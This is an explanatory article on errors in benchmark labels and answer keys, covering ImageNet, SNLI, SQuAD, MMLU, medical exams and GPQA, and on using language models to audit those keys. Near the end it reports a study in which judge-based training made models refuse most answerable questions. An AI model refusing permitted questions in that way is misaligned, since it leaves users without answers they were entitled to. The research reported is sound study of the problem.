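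Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. When they scored the original labels against the new ones, as they would a model's guesses, the result was 90.02%. Two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher, at 90.55% and 90.54%.

The link between the two scores could be weaker because the last images that models learn to recognise tend to be hard ones, and raters make mistakes on those too. But the images with several correct labels provide more direct evidence. On images labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, a system that picked at random from the correct labels would match ImageNet's recorded label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, so it had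 evidently learned which of several visible objects ImageNet's label was likely to name. That raises its score without making it any better at recognising desktop computers.

### Counting the wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated how many labels were wrong in ten widely used datasets. For ImageNet, they used the class probabilities from a ResNet-50 model to flag 5,440 images with suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then judged whether each flagged image showed the original label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three workers saw the original label in the image, the label counted as an error. There were 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set, which later papers quote as 6%. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%.

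The 5.8% is a minimum, because the workers saw only flagged images. When experts checked a sample of the unflagged images, they found problems with 16%, so Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true figure for ImageNet was closer to 20%. However, more than half of the problems in that sample were images that fit both the original label and another one, so the original label was incomplete but not wrong. If you count only images that the experts thought did not fit the original label, their review implies an error rate of about 9%.

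Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole validation set, but it greatly changed their ranking on the mislabelled images that had a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large model, matched the wrong labels more often than any other model but ranked 29th against the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at learning the patterns in annotators' mistakes.

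The reversal is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model gives one answer per image, so if it matches a wrong label it cannot also match the corrected one, which makes some reversal almost inevitable. The corrections also came from ResNet-50's suggestions, which probably favoured similar models, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the first two places.

### ImageNet in 2026

Volkov and colleagues have relabelled the whole validation set from scratch. Earlier teams had relabelled only part of it, such as the 20% and 40% samples that *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes, or had used models to choose which images people should check. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators instead of using crowd workers, and gave them groups of related classes so that they could learn the differences before labelling. The annotators drew a box around each object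 and could discuss difficult cases.

They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one correct label. Earlier relabelling efforts put that share between 11% and 22%, but the share depends on how closely annotators look. At first the team labelled every visible object, even a sock a few dozen pixels wide. They later labelled only objects that stand out at first sight, because otherwise the labels depended on how long each annotator kept looking.

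The new labels help some models much more than others:

| Model | What it learned from | Score on original labels | Score on new labels | Single-label images with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet's training labels | 89.8% | 90.5% | 36.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Images and captions from the web | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
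| GPT-5.4 | General text and images | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | General text and images | 71.0% | 77.0% | 45.7% |

The last column gives accuracy on the new labels. EVA-02 has the highest overall score on both sets of labels, but it does worst on the images whose original label was wrong. Scores generally rise on the new labels partly because a third of the images now have several acceptable answers. That can't explain the results in the last column, because those images have only one correct label.

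The published figures also give a minimum for EVA-02's wrong-key match rate, *q*. Excluding the images that show no valid class leaves 48,114, of which 4,150 have a wrong original label. EVA-02 matched the original label on 91.33% of the 48,114, or about 43,940 images. Among the images with a correct original label, it gave an acceptable answer on about 42,570. At least 1,370 or so of its matches must therefore be on images with a wrong label, so *q* is at least 1,370 / 4,150, or 33%.

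With 1,000 classes, chance could account for almost none of these matches. Some probably arise from confusing similar classes, because the wrong label is often a lookalike, such as a similar species of snake. Others probably come from training on labels with the same errors. Both kinds of match help explain how EVA-02 scores almost exactly the ceiling of 91.4% while getting about 3% of the correctly labelled images wrong. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives no minimum above zero.

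GPT-5.4 is still almost 14 points behind EVA-02 on the new labels. That gap partly reflects how researchers convert a chatbot's words into one of 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on 625 of the classes. The model LLaVA-OneVision often answered with a name that was not on the list. When the researchers replaced each such answer with the listed name closest in meaning, the model's score on the original labels rose from 43.4% to 52.7%. The number of options had a larger effect. On one set of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% when choosing among the recorded label and three random ones, but 74.7% when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

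The new labels also have weaknesses. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they could see models' suggestions while they worked. Volkov and colleagues admit that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, and in about half of the cases the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own. A further round of checking is under way.

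### SNLI and the habits of annotators

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Samuel Bowman and three colleagues released it in 2015 with about 570,000 sentence pairs. They showed workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely true of the picture (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The caption is called the premise and each new sentence a hypothesis.

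For about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI, including the whole test set, four workers chose a label in addition to the person who wrote the hypothesis. The recorded label is the one that at least three of these five people chose. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs. About 2% had no majority, and researchers leave those out of the scoring. The recorded label doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or three to two, and a model loses as much credit for an answer that two people chose as for one that nobody chose.

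In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SNLI's hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, because a hypothesis such as "The man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others. The classifier scored 67%, while always guessing the most common label would score about 34%.

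It could do this because workers who have to write many sentences quickly use the same shortcuts. To write a false sentence, they often added "nobody" or "no", or said that the person in the caption was sleeping. To write a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they tended to add a reason or a purpose. Researchers call these revealing patterns annotation artefacts.

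An artefact is a different problem from a wrong label, because even if every label in SNLI were correct, the hypothesis-only classifier would still get most of them right without doing the task. Gururangan and colleagues also tested three of the best models of the time, which did see the premise. These models scored about 85 to 87% on the whole test set, but only about 69 to 73% on the items the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. Those items may also be harder for other reasons, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much the models relied on artefacts. It does show that their overall scores overstated how well they did inference on items without obvious giveaways.

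### When annotators disagree for good reasons

Given the premise "A man in a suit stands at a microphone in front of a crowd" and the hypothesis "A man is giving a speech", one annotator might choose entailment, while another might choose neutral because the man could be about to sing. Both understand the sentences, but they disagree about how certain a hypothesis must be to count as entailed.

In 2020 Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published ChaosNLI, which has 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 items from SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI. They chose items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. On about a quarter of the SNLI items, the majority of the 100 annotators chose a different label from the recorded one. Models did very well on items where the 100 annotators mostly agreed, and little better than chance where they were most divided.

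Samples this large make it hard to blame all disagreement on carelessness. If one annotator in ten makes a mistake, 100 labels should split roughly 90 to 10. Carelessness could explain a 55 to 45 split only if nearly half of the annotators had made the same mistake. Researchers now call disagreement between defensible readings "human label variation", a term from a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank. On items like these, they can compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of human answers instead of checking whether the model's answer matches one label.

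Annotators do make mistakes as well, so the difficulty is telling the two apart. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* adapts a model from psychological testing for this purpose. The tendency of annotator *i* to give the correct label to item *j* on occasion *t* is

μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ stands for the true label, βⱼ for the item's difficulty, ρᵢ for the annotator's lasting tendencies, such as carelessness or expertise, and σᵢⱼₜ for passing influences, such as tiredness. A second version adds δᵢⱼ, a stable difference in how this annotator reads this item. In that version, two people can give different labels and each be right by their own reading.

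To estimate these parts, the researchers used 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI items, which another team had asked four annotators to label, with a reason for each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label that its own annotator later rejects was probably a mistake, while one that the annotator still accepts but others reject is more likely to reflect real disagreement.

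When the researchers counted every label that differed from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). They conclude that individual readings describe this task better than a single shared truth.

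Their test, which measured how often annotators accepted each other's labels, supports a more mixed conclusion. By their criterion, individual readings should make the variances for the labeller and for particular pairs of labeller and judge far larger than the variance between items. The estimates were 0.02 and 0.23, compared with 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was between judges, which suggests that some people were stricter than others. These figures are not very secure because there were only four annotators. A judge accepted a typical label about 90% of the time, so disagreements were a minority of cases.

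### SQuAD and the human baseline

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, is a reading test that Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. Workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia, wrote more than 100,000 questions about them and highlighted the answer to each in the text. At least two more workers highlighted their own answers to each test question.

There are two metrics, and both ignore capital letters, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the output is identical to a recorded answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the output's words that are in the recorded answer, recall *R* is the share of the recorded answer's words that are in the output, and

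F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If there are several recorded answers, the best result counts.

Suppose a paragraph contains the sentence "Work began in the spring of 1924, and the bridge opened in the spring of 1932." The question is when the bridge opened, and the only recorded answer is "the spring of 1932".

| Output | Correct? | Exact match | *P* | *R* | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the spring of 1932 | Yes | 1 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
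| 1932 | Yes | 0 | 1/1 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| the spring of 1924 | No | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The short correct answer fails on exact match, and its F1 is lower than that of the wrong year.

Rajpurkar and colleagues used the same metrics to measure human performance. They treated the second worker's answer to each question as a human attempt and scored it against the other workers' answers. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The researchers noted that most mismatches were about whether to include inessential words rather than about the answer itself.

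This method underestimates people. Say three workers highlighted "the spring of 1932", "1932" and "in the spring of 1932". The second worker's answer counts as the human attempt and gets 0 on exact match, because it matches neither of the others. A system that answers "1932" gets 1, because the scoring program compares it with all three answers, including the second worker's. Systems could also learn how much text SQuAD's workers tended to highlight from around 87,000 training questions, while the workers had only brief instructions.

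In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44% and 82.65% on exact match, just above the human score of 82.30% that the SQuAD leaderboard listed by then. News outlets reported that machines could now read better than humans. On F1, people were still more than two points ahead. Even clearly beating the human score on both metrics would only have shown that a system was better than another worker at predicting which text the workers had highlighted.

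Simone Tedeschi and colleagues reviewed claims of superhuman performance on SQuAD and SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). They found that people and systems had often answered different sets of items, that some recorded answers were wrong, and that benchmark papers gave little information about who the human participants were or what they were paid. They concluded that the comparisons did not justify calling the systems superhuman. Their criticism leaves open whether a fair comparison would have favoured people or machines.

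### Using language models to find wrong labels

Language models are now good enough to help check annotators' labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) examined four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They took 160 items from each, had GPT-4 and PaLM 2 label them using four prompts, and averaged the results. When the models disagreed with the recorded label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either answer, then discussed any disagreements between themselves.

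| Dataset | What it tests | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries of news articles | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Replies in a dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The experts sided with the models in a little under half of the disagreements. When the models were more than 95% confident, the recorded label was wrong in over two thirds of cases.

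The two datasets with the most errors had been annotated with care. Their makers trained the annotators in pilot studies and reported agreement of about 0.7 on measures related to Cohen's kappa, which many researchers would consider respectable. Some of the errors may have arisen later, when another team reduced the original labels to "consistent" or "inconsistent". The experts also disagreed with one another on the disputed items, with a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterwards.

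Nahum and colleagues also had three ordinary crowd workers label each of 400 of the items. They rejected 49% of the submissions for reasons such as copied or meaningless explanations. Even among the accepted submissions, agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.07). They deliberately recruited workers with minimal qualifications, so careful selection and training might have produced much better labels.

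Correcting the recorded labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%, PaLM 2's from 71% to 81% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 83%. The accuracy of Llama 3, a much smaller model, rose only from 52% to 55%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 15%" is a relative increase on a different metric.

These gains are probably somewhat too large, because the experts checked only the items on which the models disagreed with the label. With two possible labels, every correction replaced the recorded label with the one the models chose, so their combined accuracy could only go up. The experts did not check items on which the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, so the true label error rates may be higher than those in the table, and the models' true accuracy may be lower than the corrected scores.

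Two smaller models had trained on other items from the same four datasets, with the original labels. One was a version of the language model DeBERTa that had first trained on several inference datasets. It had the highest accuracy both before and after the corrections, at 87%. The other, which started from plain DeBERTa, fell from 76% to 73%, and from second place to sixth among the nine models. "Consistent" was too rare in the original labels, and this model seems to have learned to use it too rarely as well. Of the items whose labels the experts changed, 58% were in fact consistent, but the model labeled only 36% as consistent. The selective checking may have exaggerated its fall, since it could not gain a point on an item where it was right and both the annotators and the larger models were wrong.

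## Exam questions with collected answer keys: MMLU

Crowd workers can say whether a photograph shows a school bus, but few could write a fair question about constitutional law, so benchmark makers turned to exams for harder subjects because exams already come with answers. The best-known exam-based benchmark is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and six colleagues released in 2020. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, with one letter recorded as the correct answer.

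For several years, almost every company that released a language model quoted its MMLU score. Leading models now get so many of the questions right that developers have moved on to harder tests. MMLU is still useful for studying answer keys because experts and models have reviewed thousands of its questions.

### What an MMLU key records

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, university course material and questions for readers of textbooks. They copied the published answer along with each question. An MMLU key therefore records the answer that a teacher, an examining body or an unnamed website contributor considered correct.

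Examining bodies usually drop a question if strong candidates keep getting it wrong. Practice questions on a website rarely get that kind of scrutiny, and copying them adds more mistakes. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes cases where the source gave B as the answer and MMLU has C. It also points out that MMLU's makers documented their procedure in so little detail that errors are hard to trace.

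Even a correct key records only which of four options is best, and picking an option is easier than producing an answer. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Some of that drop comes from the format rather than missing knowledge, because a question that asks for "the true statement" about a tooth makes little sense without the options.

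Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, but no group of experts sat the test. For subjects based on a real exam, the researchers used the 95th-percentile score on that exam, such as 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the other subjects, they made an educated guess. Crowd workers with no special training did answer MMLU questions and scored 34.5%.

In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra model had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. The model beat the human expert score by 0.2 points, but that score was partly guesswork. A real expert taking MMLU would also have lost points where the answer key was wrong, and nobody had yet systematically counted those errors.

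### MMLU-Redux

*Are We Done with MMLU?* gave the first systematic count of errors in MMLU. Fourteen experts re-annotated 3,000 questions for a dataset called MMLU-Redux, and a later version covers 5,700 questions, with 100 from each subject. The annotators first judged whether each question and its options were clear. If so, they checked the answer, using the original source where they could find it, and recorded whether the key was right, a different option was right, several options were right, or none was.

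The paper estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error. The rate was highest in virology, where experts found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. One recorded answer was to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

The 6.49% differs from the wrong-key rate *e* because it also includes unclear questions and questions with more than one right answer. A system can match the key on those questions without being wrong, so a score above 93.5% on MMLU would not prove that a model was reproducing wrong keys.

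### Twelve models against the key

On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint in which they used current models to look for more wrong answer keys. According to the EconoTimes article *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 5,406 MMLU questions through twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key.

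MMLU-Redux had already corrected 34 of those keys. Yue and Vance examined the remaining 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six questions unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose a different option from the models.

One of the questions asks what happens to US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when someone in the United States buys an entertainment system made in China. The recorded answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same.

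The models were right, as the standard formula for GDP shows:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *NX*

Here *C* is consumption, *I* investment, *G* government spending and *NX* net exports (exports minus imports). If a household spends $500 on an imported system, *C* rises by $500 and *NX* falls by $500, so GDP does not change. GDP measures what a country produces, and this purchase does not change American production. Whoever wrote the key seems to have subtracted the import and forgotten that the purchase also counts as consumption.

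This is good evidence of capability, because a system that only reproduced the record would have given the recorded answer, and none of the twelve models did on these questions. The strongest evidence is the 34 keys that the MMLU-Redux experts had rejected before Yue and Vance ran their models. For the other 29, the reviewers were checking questions they had picked because the models agreed, which made it easier to side with the models. Even if the original key were right on all six unresolved questions, the models' shared answer would still have been right on 61 of 69, or 88%.

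The 63 wrong keys matter less for comparing these models with one another. Giving credit for the 61 shared correct answers would raise every model's score by the same 1.1 points and not change their ranking. Wrong keys can change the ranking only on questions where the models give different answers.

### The wrong keys that did not unite the models

The 5,406 questions included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected. Only 34 of those keys conflicted with the answers of all twelve models. Relying on unanimity to find wrong keys would have missed the other 51, or 60% of the errors experts already knew about.

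Any matches with a wrong key must also be among those 51 questions because, by definition, no model matched the key on the 34 unanimous ones. EconoTimes doesn't break down the answers to the 51. On each, either at least one model gave the recorded wrong answer, or all twelve rejected it but split between other options. Each model's wrong-key match rate, *q*, could therefore be anywhere from 0, if it matched the key on none of the 51, to 51/85, or 60%, if it matched on all of them.

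The two ends of that range would support very different conclusions. If *q* is near zero, the models mostly avoided the key's wrong answer but did not agree on another. If it is near 60%, they often gave the recorded wrong answer, and their scores on the test are slightly too high. Yue and Vance have released their comparison data, so others can calculate the exact rate for each model. Adding the 29 newly found errors to the 85 would make *q* misleadingly low, because Yue and Vance found those 29 by searching for questions on which no model matched the key.

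The effect on any one score is small either way. The 51 questions make up 0.9% of the set, so matching all of those wrong keys would raise a model's score by less than one percentage point. But two leading models can easily differ by that little on a test both have nearly mastered.

### Contamination and shared mistakes

A model might match a wrong answer in the key because MMLU was in its training data. Developers rarely disclose their training data, but there is indirect evidence. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a 2024 test by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option exactly 57% of the time. Some options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in an obvious series, but guessing probably doesn't explain that many exact matches.

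*Are We Done with MMLU?* compared models' scores on flawed and sound questions to look for memorisation, and suggested that some models may have learned the recorded answers. But some of the flawed questions are only unclear, and their recorded answers may well be the best available. Accuracy on the flawed questions is therefore a poor estimate of *q*.

If the twelve models had memorised MMLU's key, they did not rely on it for the 63 questions, but they may have relied on memory of something else. When MMLU's makers miscopied an answer, the original exam may still be online with the right one, and a model that had memorised the exam would contradict MMLU without working anything out. MMLU-Redux has also been public since 2024, so its corrections may be in the training data of newer models. That could explain some of the 34 questions whose errors MMLU-Redux had found, but not the other 29.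 Pure recall is also a poor explanation for the imports question, because a model can get it right by applying a formula from introductory economics.

The signs of memorisation are weaker for medical questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each of their twelve models the first half of each of 180 exam questions and asked for the rest. When they named the dataset and asked for the exact text, 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly word for word, compared with 4 when they did not name it. A model could still remember which answer goes with a condition without remembering the question's wording.

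Twelve models could also agree because they have all picked up the same mistake. They were not misled by the common belief that imports reduce GDP, but other mistakes are harder to avoid. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) tested five models on 59 questions about documents in which a serious error was later officially corrected. One of the documents was a European Union regulation on plastics that touch food. The published text made a test optional, and the correction made it mandatory.

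The models gave neither version in 57% of their answers, and the erroneous version in 45% of the rest. All five models gave the same version on nine questions, and on three of those, including the one about plastics, it was the erroneous one.

The models' unanimous answer was wrong on a third of these nine questions, though that is a very small sample. The result probably differs from MMLU's because nobody can work out from first principles whether a regulation requires a test. A model must have read the corrected text, and uncorrected copies still circulate. In subjects that depend on this kind of recall, agreement between models is much weaker evidence that the answer key is wrong.

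Agreement also means less when the models are weak or the questions very hard. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) generated eight candidate answers to each of many medical questions. When all eight agreed, the shared answer differed from the key in 13.4% of cases on MedQA, a set of US licensing questions, and in 79.0% on MedXpertQA, which is much harder. Some of those keys may be wrong, but it is very unlikely that four out of five are. Eight candidate answers can easily repeat one misunderstanding, whereas Yue and Vance compared twelve models from three companies.

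When models all miss a question, it also matters whether they agree on another answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* records how 71 older models did on 13,868 MMLU questions. None of the 71 matched the key on a law question about a new candidate for state representative, which makes the key worth checking. But the dataset records only whether each answer was marked right or wrong, so it cannot show whether the models chose the same alternative, as strong models would tend to if the key were wrong.

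### A model audits medical answer keys

Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the models they were evaluating, judge the keys directly. Their full study covers 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. Claude examined 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, all 107 that the twelve main models all missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve got right.

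The auditor saw each question, its options and the key, but not the models' answers or the group that the question came from. It chose its own answer before judging the key, and it flagged 136 questions. A second reviewer, also a model, re-examined every flag under instructions to defend the published key. A flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key, and 125 flags stood.

| Group of questions | Audited | Flags that stood | Key wrong | Key outdated | Another option equally defensible | Ambiguous or flawed |
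|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 | 4 | 2 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 | 18 | 1 | 22 | 24 |
| All twelve models got right | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 125 questions counted among the 136, the reviewers judged only 22 to have wrong keys and 3 to have outdated ones. The other 100 had an equally good alternative answer or were ambiguous. Some had typing errors in the options, and one referred to a figure missing from the dataset. Others came from PubMedQA, where the answer is "yes", "no" or "maybe" and people can reasonably disagree about when a cautious finding amounts to a "yes".

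The models' agreement was also a weaker signal here than on MMLU. On 94 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight chose the same alternative to the key. The flag stood on 59 of the 94, and the reviewer's own answer matched the models' on 45. The two results are not directly comparable because Nananukul and Kejriwal counted eight of twelve as agreement while Yue and Vance required all twelve, and their twelve included some small models.

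Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. Much of that rise was automatic because all twelve models had missed 65 of the removed questions. Dropping those 65 had to raise every score, whether or not the auditor was right about the keys. They account for 1.9 of the 3.0 points DeepSeek V4 Flash gained.

Removing the flagged questions changed the order of the models only by breaking one tie. DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had both scored 86.83%, or 2,671 questions. Without the flagged questions, Flash scored 89.87% and Pro 89.56%, or 2,652 and 2,643 of the remaining 2,951. Every model had missed 65 of the flagged questions. On the other 60, Flash had matched the key 19 times and Pro 28 times. Only six of those 60 keys were wrong or outdated, so Pro's extra matches don't prove that it had learned wrong answers. However, whether two models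 tie can depend on how evaluators treat ambiguous questions.

No clinician checked the audit. The closest thing to a human check came from a separate part of the study, in which a licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 grading decisions on randomly drawn answers. The veterinarian could also flag answer keys that looked wrong, and flagged two.

### When models check the keys that grade models

The main benefit is that a model can read every question on a test, in every subject, and give a reason for each objection. Yue and Vance used models to find 29 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had not corrected. Human experts can then review a few dozen disputed questions instead of several thousand.

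*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked answer keys on a small scale. The researchers started with 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams. They flagged those that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key, then compared each with the original exam materials. Two keys from a high-school exam were wrong, including one that listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other flagged questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not seen. Replacing every disputed key with the models' answer would have made some correct keys wrong.

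The medical audit's second reviewer was meant to prevent this, but telling a model to argue the other side may not do much. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a devil's-advocate instruction changed none of 746 unanimous verdicts. Showing the models retrieved counter-evidence worked better, overturning 14.0 to 26.5% of the wrong verdicts, though also 3.3 to 5.5% of the correct ones. The medical audit had a different setup, and its reviewer did reject 11 flags, but these results suggest that a reviewer with a textbook would be a better check than one with only an instruction.

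A model auditor is also least likely to notice the errors that it shares with the models under test. If a wrong key matches a popular misconception, the models give the recorded answer and are marked correct, so nothing looks wrong. The medical auditor flagged none of the 60 questions it checked from the 1,448 that all twelve models got right. With a sample that small, up to 5% of the group, or about 70 questions, could still be flawed. A larger sample would not reveal any keys that reflect a mistake the auditor also makes. To find those, human experts would have to check a random sample of the whole test without seeing the key or any model's answer.

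Correcting an answer key only where models' answers differ from it tends to inflate scores, as it probably did when Nahum and colleagues corrected annotators' labels. If benchmark makers keep doing this without outside evidence, the key will drift towards the auditing models' answers, and a high score will increasingly show agreement with those models.

The consequences are more serious if developers also train on the corrected answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), researchers trained two models with rewards from either an answer key or a strict judge model that wrongly rejected some correct answers. They then asked about present-day places that the models already knew. The two models refused to answer 61% and 80% of these questions after training on the judge's verdicts, compared with 1% and 11% after training on the answer key.

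The researchers also tried rejecting answers at random, at a rate that made the models abstain just as often overall. The first model then refused 17% of these questions and the second refused 63%. So most of the damage came from which answers the judge had rejected for the first model, and from how many it had rejected for the second.

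## Questions and keys written by experts: GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU's makers copied existing questions and answers, including the mistakes. Specialists wrote new questions for two later benchmarks. David Rein and seven colleagues released GPQA in 2023, after having other specialists answer each question as a check. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025. They kept only questions that leading models failed. GPQA's check tends to remove questions with wrong answer keys, while HLE's filter tends to collect them.

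### How GPQA was made

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has a main set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One example, on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, asks for which of four mitochondrial proteins a father is least likely to pass a mutation to his children. The answer is the only one of the four whose gene is in mitochondrial DNA, which children normally inherit from their mother.

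A specialist wrote each GPQA question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field answered the question and gave feedback, which the writer could use to revise it. A third specialist answered the revised version. Finally, three skilled people from outside the field tried it with unrestricted web access. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), these outsiders spent more than half an hour per question on average but got only 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

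The specialists who checked the questions matched the writer's answer 65% of the time, counting every question that GPQA's makers collected. One of the makers discusses this figure in a post on the website of New York University (NYU). The team read all the specialists' responses, and in 25% of the mismatches the specialist had admitted or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement gives

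0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.74

or 74%. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* wrongly describes the 74% as expert accuracy after discounting flawed questions. The adjustment was for specialists' mistakes, and the flawed questions stayed in.

Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly. Both specialists also had to match the key, unless one matched it and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

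According to the NYU post, GPQA cost about $120,000, with experts earning almost $100 an hour. Its rough breakdown is two hours per question: 30 minutes to write it, 15 for each specialist and 20 for each outsider.

### Expert agreement as an estimate of the ceiling

The post uses expert agreement to estimate the score ceiling. If specialists disagree with the writer, the question may well contain a mistake or have no single right answer. On this reasoning, the 74% agreement rate estimates the share of sound questions, and evaluators should be wary of comparing models that score above it. Mistakes in a benchmark would make the highest scores unreliable, but lower scores would still be informative as long as models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to match the answer key on the flawed ones.

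The post adds that a model could still score above the ceiling by predicting question writers' mistakes. Its example is a physics question that refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum state. One specialist pointed out that this wording is wrong, because Kraus operators describe a process that changes a state. Another accepted the answer and noted that you could find it by eliminating the options that break certain mathematical conditions. An expert can therefore match the key on a badly worded question without sharing the writer's confusion.

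The agreement rate equals the ceiling only under fairly special conditions. Let *s* be the share of sound questions, *x* the share of those on which a specialist agrees with the key, and *y* the share of flawed questions on which a specialist agrees with it. Then

agreement = *sx* + (1 − *s*)*y*

so *s* = (agreement − *y*) / (*x* − *y*). Agreement equals *s* if specialists always match the key on sound questions (*x* = 1) and never on flawed ones (*y* = 0), or if the two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

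The share of sound questions implied by a 74% agreement rate depends on how often specialists make mistakes without noticing. Suppose they match a quarter of the flawed keys, as they would by guessing. If they make no unnoticed mistakes on sound questions, 65% of the questions are sound [(0.74 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25)]. If they get a fifth of the sound questions wrong without noticing, the share is 89% [(0.74 − 0.25) / (0.8 − 0.25)]. The post acknowledges that specialists in the same subfield can know quite different things.

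The estimate is even less useful for Diamond, because its makers selected questions on which specialists agreed with the key. The post estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, with a guess near the top of that range.

### Current scores on GPQA Diamond

GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond when GPQA came out. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%. The highest score Vals AI recorded was 95.45%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Vals AI no longer tests new models on Diamond because the top scores are so close together, and Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index in September for the same reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

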